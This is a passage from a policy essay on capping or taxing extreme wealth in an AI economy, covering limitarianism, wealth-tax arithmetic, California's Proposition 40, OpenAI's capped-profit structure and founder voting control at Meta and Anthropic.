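Dick Timmer, another philosopher, treats a high wealth limit as a presumption to use when we know too little about how people got their money. In Justice Everywhere's *Can Someone Be Too Rich?*, Timmer argues that a society in which nobody exceeds some high limit is more likely to be compatible with political equality and with meeting urgent needs. Laws also often set somewhat arbitrary thresholds, such as speed limits and voting ages.

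I think these replies understate the problem that the threshold poses for the democratic argument, because different thresholds address different kinds of power. Suppose rich people spend 1% of their wealth on politics each year. Someone with $10 million spends $100,000, which could matter in a city election but hardly at all in a national one. The founder spends $2 billion, more than either main candidate's campaign raised in most American presidential elections. A cap of $1 billion would cut that to $10 million. A cap far higher than the one Robeyns proposes would therefore achieve most of the reduction in the founder's influence, and it would affect far fewer people.

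Rich people below the limit could also pool their money. *Assessing Non-intrinsic Limitarianism*, by Volacu and Dumitru, argues that a 100% tax above the riches line would not fully achieve political equality. With a cap of $100 million, matching the founder's present fortune would take 2,000 households at the limit. They could pool that much, but they would first have to agree on what they wanted. Robeyns accepts that a cap would not be enough by itself.

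**Relative wealth.** Robert Huseby objects that political inequality comes from gaps in wealth between people, not from riches as such. In a poor country, someone with €5 million may dominate politics without reaching Robeyns's limit. Caranti and Alì, in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, think that proportional limits would protect political equality better than an absolute limit. A related complaint, which *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* calls the redundancy objection, is that other principles of justice already capture everything limitarianism identifies.

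Robeyns accepts that the democratic argument may call for a relative limit. She still thinks governments should act at the top of the distribution, because poor people who receive more money will mostly spend it on living better, and any donations they make will be small.

In 2016, Israel barred senior managers at banks and insurers from earning more than 35 times their company's lowest salary. Some companies responded by raising the wages of contract workers so that managers could keep their high pay. A wealth limit set at a multiple of what ordinary households own might give rich people a similar incentive to make those households wealthier, though a single rich person has much less control over the country's wealth than a bank has over its payroll.

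A relative limit would also work better during rapid economic growth. The median American household owned about $193,000 in 2022, so a $100 million cap is about 520 times the median. If AI made typical households ten times richer, the same cap would be only about 52 times the median. A relative limit would rise with typical household wealth, but would hardly move if AI enriched only a few owners.

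**Effort and investment.** With a 100% tax, someone who has reached the limit gains nothing financially from earning more. A commenter on Claassen and Robeyns (2024), in *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?*, imagines a restaurateur whose third branch brings the business to $10 million. Opening a fourth would mean more work for no reward, and if it never opens, the people who would have eaten there lose out too.

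Robeyns takes this objection seriously. She cites a common view among economists that a top income tax rate of about 70% raises the most revenue. That undermines a 100% rate as a way to pay for unmet needs, and she accepts that a government that cares most about those needs should choose the rate that raises the most money. The democratic argument survives because it aims to equalise influence rather than raise revenue. Robeyns adds that people also work for esteem, enjoyment and a sense of commitment.

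Claassen and Robeyns point out that founders could hand over most of their wealth without giving up their companies. They could keep the votes while a public fund, a charitable foundation or the workers received the profits. This would reassure many founders, but it would remove much less of their power, since Christiano's fourth mechanism depends on who directs a firm. The economist Jean Drèze finds the case against extreme wealth persuasive but is less satisfied with the reply on incentives. In *Limitarianism and its limits*, Drèze (2025) also finds it curious that Robeyns's discussion of practical steps omits the pros and cons of a straight cap.

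No modern market economy has tried a general wealth cap, so nobody knows how much effort or investment one would discourage. The loss would depend heavily on the threshold. A €10 million cap would affect many owners of medium-sized firms and many individual investors in start-ups. A $1 billion cap would affect a few thousand people worldwide, most of whom have already built their companies. Inheritance limits should discourage founders even less. Under a scheme named after the Italian thinker Eugenio Rignano, people could leave their children most of what they had earned but much less of what they had inherited. That would break up dynasties, but it would not stop a founder from becoming extremely powerful within ten years.

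### How quickly a fortune outgrows a tax

Whether an annual wealth tax can act as a cap depends on how fast fortunes grow. Suppose a fortune earns a return of *r* over a year, and the government then takes a fraction *t* of the total. The owner ends the year with (1 + *r*)(1 − *t*) times the starting amount. The fortune stops growing when *t* = *r* / (1 + *r*), which makes that multiple equal to one.

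The table below ignores the owner's spending and any other taxes, and assumes that the tax applies to the whole fortune.

| Annual return | Tax rate that stops growth | Time to double with no tax | Time to double with a 5% annual tax | Time to regain a one-time 5% levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6.5% | 10 years | 42 years | 40 weeks |
| 15% | 13% | 5 years | 7.8 years | 19 weeks |
| 30% | 23% | 2.6 years | 3.3 years | 10 weeks |
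| 100% | 50% | 1 year | 1.1 years | 4 weeks |

At a 7% annual return, a 5% annual wealth tax nearly stops a fortune from growing. At a 30% return, the same tax delays each doubling by only about eight months, and the owner recovers from a one-time 5% levy in less than three months.

Under a 5% annual wealth tax, a founder's $200 billion fortune grows to $217 billion after five years if it earns a 7% return, and to $575 billion if it earns 30%. In the second case, the government collects about $104 billion over the five years, but the tax fails to limit the fortune, which almost triples.

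Most proposed rates are lower still. The Ultra Millionaires Tax Act of 2024 would charge 2% a year on wealth above $50 million and 3% above $1 billion, according to EconoFact. Any fortune that earns more than about 3.1% a year would keep growing despite the tax.

Rates like these would have had a real effect in the past. A report from Cal State Fullerton gives the wealth of the 400 richest Americans as about 2% of national output in 1982 and 20% in 2025. Their wealth therefore grew about 5.5% a year faster than the economy. By the same formula, an extra annual tax of around 5% would have kept their share roughly constant, assuming the tax did not change how they invested or where they lived. This is only a rough guide, because the people in the 400 changed over that period.

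A much steeper tax can act as a cap when returns are ordinary. Holtzblatt's *Analysis of Wealth Tax Option* (2024) examined a tax of 5% on wealth above $50 million and 10% above $250 million. At a 7% return, a very large fortune would shrink each year until the tax equalled its gains. If *W* is the fortune at the start of the year, the owner ends the year with 0.9 × 1.07*W* + $15 million. The $15 million reflects the lower rates on the first $250 million. Setting this total equal to *W* gives a ceiling of about $405 million.

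However, the founder's $200 billion fortune would fall to the ceiling very slowly, and would still exceed $1 billion after 150 years. The ceiling is also sensitive to the rate of return. It rises to $1.5 billion at a 10% return and disappears above 11.1%.

A true cap avoids this weakness because it automatically takes more when returns are higher. Someone at the limit who earns 30% in a year pays 23% of their year-end wealth, and someone who earns 100% pays half. A legislature could imitate this by linking the tax rate to each fortune's growth, but an owner at the limit would then keep none of the gain, just as under a cap.

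Returns of 30% are not unusual for the owners of successful technology firms. *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease* (Marquis, 2026) cites a Forbes count in which the world's billionaires were worth $20.1 trillion in spring 2026, up $4 trillion, or about 25%, in a year. Part of that increase came from new billionaires, and a fall in share prices could reverse much of it.

No fortune can grow at 30% a year indefinitely in an ordinary economy. After 20 years, the founder's would reach $38 trillion, more than the United States now produces in a year. But a few years of such growth might be enough to secure a lasting advantage, particularly if the founder used the money to buy chips. A 5% tax therefore may not restrain the people who gain most from AI. Restraining them would require a much higher rate or a cap, and either would face much stronger objections that it discourages effort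 and investment.

### OpenAI's limit on investor returns

OpenAI tried a different kind of cap, on investors' returns. It began in 2015 as a non-profit but found that donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples to later ones. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose mission was to benefit humanity. If OpenAI ever captured a large part of the world's income, the non-profit would therefore receive most of that money.

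The cap was generous, since someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion. An investment that earns 30% a year takes about 17.5 years to grow a hundredfold, and one that earns 7% takes 68. Investors could also put their returns into another AI company, so the structure never limited how much any one person could own. The press reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in less than four years.

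In May 2025 Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would replace this structure with ordinary shares. He said capped profits had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. OpenAI also needed a lot of money, and investors wanted the caps removed. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could have halved a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

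OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to receive more if the company's value rose enough.

Whether this was a good deal for the non-profit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Under the old terms, it would have received nothing from the capped shares until investors and employees had reached their limits, and everything after that. If those limits total *C* and the company is eventually worth *V*, the old terms give the non-profit *V* − *C* and the new terms give it 0.26*V*, leaving aside its right to extra shares. The old terms are better for the non-profit once *V* exceeds about 1.35*C*, so it gave up the most in the scenario the cap was designed for, in which one company becomes extraordinarily rich.

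OpenAI's cap was a private agreement, so the company and its investors could renegotiate it when it became inconvenient, although the attorneys general had some influence over the terms. A cap set by statute is better protected because only a legislature or a court could remove it, but Congress ended Roosevelt's limit on salaries after only about six months.

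## Whether large fortunes can be taxed in practice

A tax on large fortunes has to become law over the objections of the people who would pay it. Officials then have to value each fortune and collect the tax before its owner moves away. The closest thing to a real test came in November 2026, when Californians voted on Proposition 40. This one-time levy to pay for healthcare would not have capped anyone's wealth, but it targeted many of the people who have gained most from AI, and several of them spent heavily to defeat it.

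### What Proposition 40 would have taxed

A healthcare union proposed the measure to make up for federal spending cuts. Billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026, would have owed 5% of their net worth, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. The tax would have covered shares, private businesses, art and intellectual property, but generally not real estate, pensions or retirement accounts. The state would have had to spend 90% of the money on healthcare and the rest on education, food assistance and running the tax.

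*The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act* (Jimenez, 2025) applies the 5% tax to the whole fortune, not only the part above $1 billion. It phases the rate in to avoid a sudden $50 million bill at the threshold. Someone with $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5%, or about $26 million, and someone with $1.1 billion would have paid the full $55 million. Doti (2026), in *California Billionaires Tax Raises Hard Questions of Fairness, Constitutionality*, points out that this amounts to a 55% tax on the wealth between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. That is odd, but it would have affected only people close to the threshold.

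### $100 billion or $30 billion?

The economists Gabriel Zucman, Emmanuel Saez and Jasper Boll estimated that California's billionaires owned $2.3 trillion in mid-2026. A 5% tax on that is $115 billion, which they reduced by 10% for avoidance to get about $100 billion, as Planet Money's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026) explains. According to Cal State Fullerton, the deduction was so small because the residency date had already passed, 72% of the wealth was in publicly traded shares, and the state could have audited each of the roughly 200 people affected.

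Joshua Rauh and colleagues at Stanford's Hoover Institution expected the tax to raise only about $30 billion. Press reports differ because the Hoover Institution first announced $40 billion. According to CBS News, their study found that billionaires who had already left, including Google's founders and the investor Peter Thiel, had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30% of the total. These departures explain less than half of the gap between the two estimates. If $540 billion was 30% of the total, $1.26 trillion remained, and a 5% tax on that would raise $63 billion. An estimate of $30 billion requires assuming that many more billionaires would have avoided the tax or defeated it in court.

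Zucman and Rauh also disagree about whether the people who left escaped the tax. Supporters announced the measure in late October 2025, which gave billionaires about two months to establish residency elsewhere. Zucman doubts that Google co-founder Sergey Brin did so, since Brin moved just across the Nevada border and still often commutes to Silicon Valley. Rauh thinks Brin's lawyers probably succeeded.

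Over the longer term, the state would lose some income tax, but estimates of the loss differ. Billionaires paid California $4.1 billion in income tax in 2025 (Bove, *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years*, 2026). The state's Legislative Analyst expected the levy to reduce income tax by less than $1 billion a year. The California Tax Foundation's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* (2026) put the loss at $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, including effects on the wider economy. The table shows how long the losses would take to cancel out the revenue from the levy, ignoring interest.

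| Raised by the levy | If the state loses $1 billion a year | If the state loses $4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100 years | 25 years |
| $30 billion | 30 years | 7.5 years |

Rauh calculated that the tax would cost the state a net $39 billion. CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?* reports that David Gamage, a law professor who helped write the measure, called this a "bad faith analysis" because it assumes that billionaires would keep leaving over a one-time tax. The Hoover researchers answer in Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* that a state that has taxed wealth once cannot credibly promise never to do it again, so rich people would plan for the next levy. This is a serious objection to any "one-time" tax, but it doesn't establish how many people would leave, and the researchers' own model shows a gain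 for the state in 29% of scenarios.

The Legislative Analyst forecast "tens of billions of dollars" and said the exact amount was very hard to predict. The evidence did not support a much more precise forecast.

### The case for the tax

Six winners of the Nobel Prize in economics, including Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, signed a letter supporting the California billionaire tax. Common Dreams' *Nobel-Winning Economists Say California Billionaire Tax Could Be ‘Turning Point’* quotes their claim that "extreme wealth has translated into extraordinary power". They note that billionaires accounted for 19% of spending on the 2024 federal elections, and argue that California's prosperity depends more on public spending on health, education and infrastructure than on low taxes for a few billionaires.

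According to the letter's best-known figure, billionaires paid state income tax between 2019 and 2025 equal to only 1.6% of the growth in their wealth, while an average family pays 5–6% of its income. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the family doesn't pay income tax on the rising value of its house either. But almost all of a billionaire's gains can go untaxed, whereas most families live on wages, which are taxed.

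The economists also responded to the concern that the tax would drive investment out of California. The state attracted 80% of new American venture capital in 2026, after the proposal became public, up from about 50% before 2025, according to Random Lengths News' *Taxing Billionaires To Fund Healthcare And Restore (Some) Fairness* (2026). The threat of the tax therefore did not stop an AI boom, but this is little evidence of whether the investors themselves would have stayed.

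### The vote, and what the money did

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. La Opinión's *Votantes de California rechazan la Proposición 40 para un impuesto a multimillonarios* (2026) gives the state's November 10 count as 5,913,008 against and 5,291,543 in favour. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV almost two weeks later put the "no" vote at 52%. None of these figures is certified. California announced the certification of its November 2025 election in mid-December, according to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., has Certified the Results* (2025), so the 2026 figures may still shift slightly.

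On the same day, voters approved Proposition 42 by 51.3% to 48.7%, according to CBS News. It bars new state taxes on financial assets, business interests, intellectual property and other personal property, but not on real estate. It also bans retroactive taxes except in a declared emergency. The union plans another attempt in 2028, but it would have to persuade voters to undo Proposition 42 because legislators cannot override it (Los Angeles Times, *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets*, 2026).

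Opponents of the billionaire tax gave $378.4 million to defeat it, about eleven times the $33.5 million that supporters raised. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) puts total spending against the tax and for two measures designed to nullify it at more than half a billion dollars. Brin gave over $130 million, and a group he founded put Proposition 42 on the ballot.

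The $130 million was probably a sensible investment. The measure's supporters put Brin's fortune at nearly $300 billion, so the tax could have cost him about $15 billion. If he expected to owe that much, the spending was worthwhile as long as it cut the tax's chance of passing by one percentage point. A real cap would make opponents spend far more. The imaginary firm's founder would lose $199.9 billion under a $100 million cap, so cutting the cap's chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth about $2 billion.

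It is much less clear whether the money decided the vote. Support fell by six points in the final two months, according to CalMatters' *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026), and the measure finished 2.8 points short of half. Advertising could have changed the result even if it caused only half of that fall. A union leader told the Los Angeles Times that the adverts hurt support for a separate income tax, which labour groups then spent $80 million defending.

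But Governor Gavin Newsom, the main teachers' union and Planned Parenthood also opposed the billionaire tax. In *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*, Riquelmy reports that the political scientist James Adams blames the defeat on this split among Democrats, not on the adverts. John Matsusaka, an economist who studies direct democracy, says that money does not buy votes on core values but can be used to exploit uncertainty. Voters also rejected Proposition 41, the other measure designed to nullify the tax, and made permanent the income tax on people earning more than about $360,000, which labour had defended.

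The billionaires' money let them choose some of the questions on the ballot, and one of those questions produced a lasting ban on taxing the kind of wealth they hold. The campaign does not show that billionaires can buy elections. The union put its own question on the ballot with much less money, but it could not afford a comparable campaign. The campaign-finance scholar Rick Hasen warns against generalising from a measure aimed at "literally the wealthiest people in California", but the case is relevant to a wealth cap, which would also target the wealthiest people.

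### Valuing a private AI company

If a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, an official can look up the value of a founder's stake. But AI companies can stay private for years, and some become enormous while losing money. Proposition 40 included several rules for valuing private firms, and they would have produced very different results.

The basic formula added a firm's book value (its recorded assets minus its debts) to 7.5 times its average annual profit. Under a second rule, a firm was worth at least as much as in any funding round in the previous two years. Under a third, an owner's share of the firm was presumed to be no smaller than their share of the votes.

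Suppose the imaginary firm is private, with a book value of $150 billion, average profits of $10 billion and a valuation of $2 trillion in a recent funding round. The founder holds 10% of the shares and 51% of the votes.

| Rule | Value of the founder's stake | Tax at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, using the 10% of shares | $22.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Funding round, using the 10% of shares | $200 billion | $10 billion |
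| Funding round, using the 51% of votes | $1.02 trillion | $51 billion |

The measure allowed an owner to replace a presumed value with a certified appraisal if clear and convincing evidence showed that the presumed value was badly wrong. The founder could easily document a 10% stake and would probably have avoided the $51 billion bill. The funding round is harder to assess because late investors often get protections that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares can overstate the firm's value.

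A 5% tax can tolerate valuation errors that would make a cap collected in cash unworkable. If officials value a $160 billion stake at $200 billion, a 5% tax costs the founder an extra $2 billion. Under a $100 million cap, the founder would owe $199.9 billion in cash, more than the stake would sell for. A cap would therefore have to take the shares themselves, which would make their exact price matter less.

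### Paying without selling

The founder of a listed firm could sell shares to pay a $10 billion bill, but selling would reduce the founder's control. If the founder sold 5% of the stake and the buyers' shares carried only one vote each, the founder's share of the votes would fall from 51% to about 49.6%. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had made an arrangement with the company to help pay the proposed California wealth tax without losing his stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

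Proposition 40 let people pay in five annual instalments, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance. Under this plan, the founder would have paid $2 billion a year, plus charges totalling $1.5 billion.

Owners whose tax bill exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets could also sign a contract to defer the tax on private assets until they took money out or sold. They would then pay 5% of whatever they received. The state would get more if the firm succeeded and almost nothing if it failed. The contract would still bind an owner who left California. Deferral is a good answer to the complaint that founders cannot pay tax with shares nobody will buy, though the state might wait decades for its money.

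The Billionaires Income Tax, a federal proposal, would tax billionaires every year on gains in listed shares. It would tax gains in private businesses and property only on sale, with an extra charge for the delay (Senator Fetterman's office, 2025). The founder of a private AI company could still become very powerful before paying any of this tax on the company's gains.

### How many people leave

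The best evidence on relocation comes from countries and regions that changed their wealth taxes while others did not. In *Taxing Top Wealth* (2024), Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues used Swedish and Danish population records to compare migration among the wealthiest people and those just below them as the two countries cut and then abolished their wealth taxes. They estimate that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. Firms shrink noticeably when their owners emigrate, but few owners leave, so the overall economic effect is small.

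Norway has taxed wealth since 1892. According to Planet Money, a recent working paper found that increases in that tax and in other taxes on the rich drove away at most 100 rich people. Their departure barely reduced the extra revenue.

People respond more when they can avoid a tax without leaving the country. Spain brought back its wealth tax in 2011, and every region except Madrid charged it. Within five years the number of wealthy people in Madrid had risen by 10% relative to other regions, according to Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano's *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination*. Moretti and Wilson's *Taxing Billionaires* followed the 400 richest Americans after a federal reform in 2001 made state estate taxes matter more. By 2010, about a fifth of those who had lived in states with an estate tax had moved to states without one, while about 1% had moved the other way. Most states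 still gained more from the tax than they lost from people moving away.

People can also avoid a wealth tax without moving. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2022), Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues compared Swiss cantons (regions) and found that cutting the wealth tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. About a quarter of the increase came from people moving in. Much of the rest probably came from people declaring assets they had previously hidden, since Swiss banks did not report customers' holdings to the tax office.

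California in 2026 looks more like Spain than Norway, because its wealthy residents can easily move to nearby Nevada. This evidence is a weak guide to the effects of a cap, because the studies cover taxes that take a small part of a fortune, whereas under a cap a founder would save almost all of it by leaving.

A national government can do more than a state to stop people from escaping a wealth tax. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so they would have to give up their citizenship to avoid a federal one. A bill backed by Senator Elizabeth Warren would charge people who did so 40% of their net worth above $50 million, and would audit at least 30% of those subject to the tax, according to her office. The founder would owe about $80 billion, which is more than 13 years of the bill's 3% annual tax if the fortune stayed the same size. This would deter most people from leaving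 over the annual tax. It would be much too low to enforce a cap, since the founder would still keep $120 billion after paying it.

### Attempts beyond California

Even Zucman writes that past wealth taxes "by and large, have been abject failures". Many had large loopholes. France's general wealth tax, scrapped in 2018, exempted shares in companies that their owners ran. A similar exemption would leave untaxed the company shares that make an AI founder powerful.

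Zucman's proposed replacement is a minimum tax. In the French version, anyone with more than €100 million would pay at least 2% of their wealth each year in total taxes. The National Assembly passed it in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down that October. Opponents cited the founders of the AI company Mistral as an example. A founder with a €1 billion stake in a private firm would owe up to €20 million a year and might not have that much income. Zucman suggested that founders could pay in shares.

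On November 30, 2025, about 78% of Swiss voters rejected a stricter measure, a 50% tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs to fund climate policy. Yet Swiss cantons have taxed wealth every year for generations. Swiss voters evidently accept a low annual tax on many people much more readily than a very high tax on a few.

The main federal wealth taxes proposed in the United States, including the Sanders–Khanna bill, have not become law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8085 (119th) Bill Overview* records that Warren's bill was reintroduced in the House in March 2026 and went to the Ways and Means Committee. Newsom opposed California's tax but supports a national minimum tax, partly because people could not avoid it by moving to another state. His position answers the strongest practical objection to Proposition 40, but it makes the tax depend on Congress.

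Zucman estimates that an internationally coordinated 2% minimum tax on billionaires would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year, according to DirectGov's *Minimum Tax on Billionaires*. Countries could enforce it without everyone's agreement by continuing to tax people for some years after they emigrate. In November 2024, G20 leaders agreed to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively, but they set no rate and created no obligation. The United States had already opposed a binding global tax.

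State taxes on high incomes have done better. In 2026, Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for high earners. But someone whose shares rise in value by $50 billion has no taxable income from that gain if they sell none of them.

### Taxing AI instead of its owners

A government could avoid many of these problems by taxing AI companies or the use of AI. Moving a data centre to another country is harder than changing one's own residence, and power companies already meter the electricity data centres use. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) compare taxes on tokens, computing capacity, electricity and unusually high profits. They add that Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority, which makes a tax easier to enact than most regulation.

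How much a tax raises, and which uses of AI it covers, depend on what is taxed. The imaginary firm sells $100 billion of AI services a year, so a 5% sales tax would raise $5 billion if sales did not fall. But a sales tax would miss the internal model, because nobody buys it. A tax of 10 cents per chip-hour would cover internal work too, and would raise $876 million from a million chips running all year. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $166 million from the same chips if each used 1.9 kilowatts, including cooling.

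Taxes on use are also a poor way to protect jobs. The accounting firm in the earlier example replaced $20 million in wages with $5 million of AI. A 100% tax on the AI would still leave the firm $10 million better off. American payroll taxes on the lost wages would have been about $3 million, and a tax on the firm's AI spending would need a rate of about 61% to replace them. The existing 21% corporate tax on the firm's extra $15 million of profit would raise roughly the same amount. This is a reason to tax profits rather than tokens, as long as the profits stay in the country.

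Faivre and Cen see taxes on "rents", the unusually high returns that come from scarcity or market power, as a possible response to market concentration. Officials would have to decide what a normal profit is and separate a company's AI profits from its other profits, perhaps by making it put its AI business in a subsidiary. Companies could respond by relabelling products or moving profits abroad. A tax that applied only above a certain model size or amount of training compute would encourage them to stay just below the threshold.

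Some other pitfalls are political. AI companies know more about the technology than legislators do and can lobby for exemptions that suit them, while the workers and consumers who would benefit from the tax are scattered. California's experience makes this worry plausible. Developers could also pass the cost on to poorer users and small businesses. A high tax could slow useful investment, while companies could simply pay a low one and carry on as before.

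The chip-hour tax would probably be a fee of that kind for the imaginary firm. At the assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 10 cents would add 5% to the cost of running the founder's internal model. The firm has $60 billion a year left after serving its customers, so it could pay the $876 million and keep every chip running.

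## Company control: voting shares and public ownership

The founder of the imaginary firm could pay every tax described so far and still choose its directors. A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote at its meetings. Wealth taxes and caps apply to the value of shares, but company law lets a firm separate votes from claims on profits. The usual method is dual-class shares, in which insiders' shares carry more votes than those the public can buy. In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI developers adopted structures that would let their founders give up a great deal of wealth and stay in control.

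### Meta's non-voting shares

Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta but has 60.6% of the votes, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. In October 2026 Meta announced non-voting Class C shares. Every shareholder will receive one for each share they own, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. About half the value of Zuckerberg's stake will then be in Class C shares. If he sold them all, he would own 6.7% of Meta and still have 60.6% of the votes.

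Zuckerberg may sell 20% of his Class C shares immediately, which is 10% of his whole stake, as Méndez (2026) reports in *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns*. The rest become available in quarterly portions over eight years if he keeps working full-time at the company, according to Dagens PS's *Mark Zuckerberg kan sälja Meta-aktier*. In return, he promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years.

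Meta presented the plan partly as a response to Proposition 40, the billionaire tax that Californians later rejected. But the 5% tax alone was little threat to Zuckerberg's control. On the published share counts, he could have sold about 32% of his ten-vote shares to ordinary investors before his share of the vote fell to half. Meta's need for money probably mattered more. It expects to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, largely for AI, and Zuckerberg would not support a large share issue that reduced his voting control. Meta can now sell as many Class C shares as investors will buy without reducing that control.

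A committee of Meta's board proposed that Mark Zuckerberg's special votes should end if he died, became disabled, left the company or gave up much of his stake. He refused. According to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026), ordinary shareholders had no vote on the new shares because he could approve them alone. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, announced a similar plan to let him give away his fortune and keep control (Reuters' *Facebook plans new non-voting shares to keep Zuckerberg at helm*). He dropped that plan after investors sued, according to VOL.AT's *Facebook-Chef Zuckerberg lenkt im Streit mit Investoren ein*.

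Investors have also asked Meta to phase out the special votes within seven years, in a proposal titled *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. Zuckerberg can defeat any such proposal himself. The British pension investor Railpen therefore makes a more modest request in its *Pre-declaration* (2026) that companies like Meta publish voting results for each class of share, so that outsiders can at least see how the other shareholders voted.

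### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, which began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, went further by creating voting power that carries no wealth. Through a company called Founder LLC, its seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of the seven can direct the vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The company's prospectus says that this voting power does not depend on the founders' economic stake and will not be diluted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

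Each founder also has ordinary shares, worth about $23 billion at the end of the first day's trading (Bond, 2026, *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*). Together, the seven own roughly an eighth of the company. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would leave them with about 2.5% of Anthropic, but they would still have 50.1% of the vote. The pledge is "voluntary, revocable", according to a Fortune headline (2026).

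However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through its Class T share, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, but the directors it elects could, whereas Zuckerberg faces no comparable check.

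It is less clear how well the trust would hold up in a serious dispute. Fortune describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies that let a guardian of their mission override investors. Only three companies have tried this. One attempt failed, another has already been through a crisis, and the third is Anthropic's. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 suggests why such guardians are fragile. Its non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. If the trust removed Anthropic's leaders, it could face the same threat, especially as all seven founders work there.

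### A $100 million cap and the founder's votes

A cap of $100 million would leave the imaginary founder with 0.005% of a $2 trillion firm. The law would also have to specify what happens to the founder's votes. The table compares three rules, assuming a public fund receives the founder's other $199.9 billion in shares.

| Rule | Founder's votes | Public fund's votes | Other investors' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
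| Votes stay with the founder | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Votes move with the shares | 0.03% | 50.97% | 49% |
| Special votes lapse | 0.005% | 9.995% | 90% |

Under the first rule, the founder loses 99.95% of the fortune but keeps full control. Claassen and Robeyns suggest that founders could keep their votes, which would have this effect.

Under the second arrangement, a single new owner controls the firm with a tenth of its shares, whether or not that owner is a public fund. If the state auctioned the shares as one block, the buyer would control the firm. If it divided them equally among 340 million Americans, each would receive about $590 worth, and nobody would control the firm unless many of them acted together.

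The third rule disperses control the most. Investors with 90% of the shares would get 90% of the votes, though the managers of large funds would cast many of them. The founder could remain chief executive as long as the directors wished.

Founders would have good reason to look for ways around the third rule. *Misalignment Under the Radar* describes nine arrangements that can have much the same effect as dual-class shares. In some, employees permanently sign over their votes to an insider, or a shareholder's identity determines how many votes each share carries. Another is a pyramid of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Someone who owns 51% of one company, which owns 51% of the next, controls both but has paid for only about a quarter of the second. With $100 million and one vote per share, the founder would need a chain of 14 holding companies to control the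 $2 trillion firm, and would have to find willing investors at every level. A ban on high-vote shares alone would not prevent these arrangements, so the law would need to define control by its effects.

A wealth cap that did not mention votes would also affect Meta and Anthropic very differently. Even if Zuckerberg sold all his Class C shares, his voting shares would be worth more than $100 billion, so a $100 million cap would take nearly all of them and end his voting majority. Anthropic's Class F share pays nothing, so the founders might keep it under any cap.

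One answer is to count votes as property, since investors pay for them. Google issued non-voting shares in 2014, and the next year it calculated that it owed their holders $522 million because the shares had traded at a discount to its voting shares. If a vote added 1% to a share's price, all the votes in the imaginary firm would be worth about $20 billion, and the founder's 51% about $10 billion, or a hundred times the cap. The founder's votes could be worth much more, since a controlling block is worth more than the same number of scattered votes.

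### Half of each AI company for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable only in newly issued shares. Unlike a wealth cap, which takes shares from rich people, the tax would apply regardless of who owns the company. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the government, which would then own half. It would have to do this for each class of share, so the government would also get high-vote shares.

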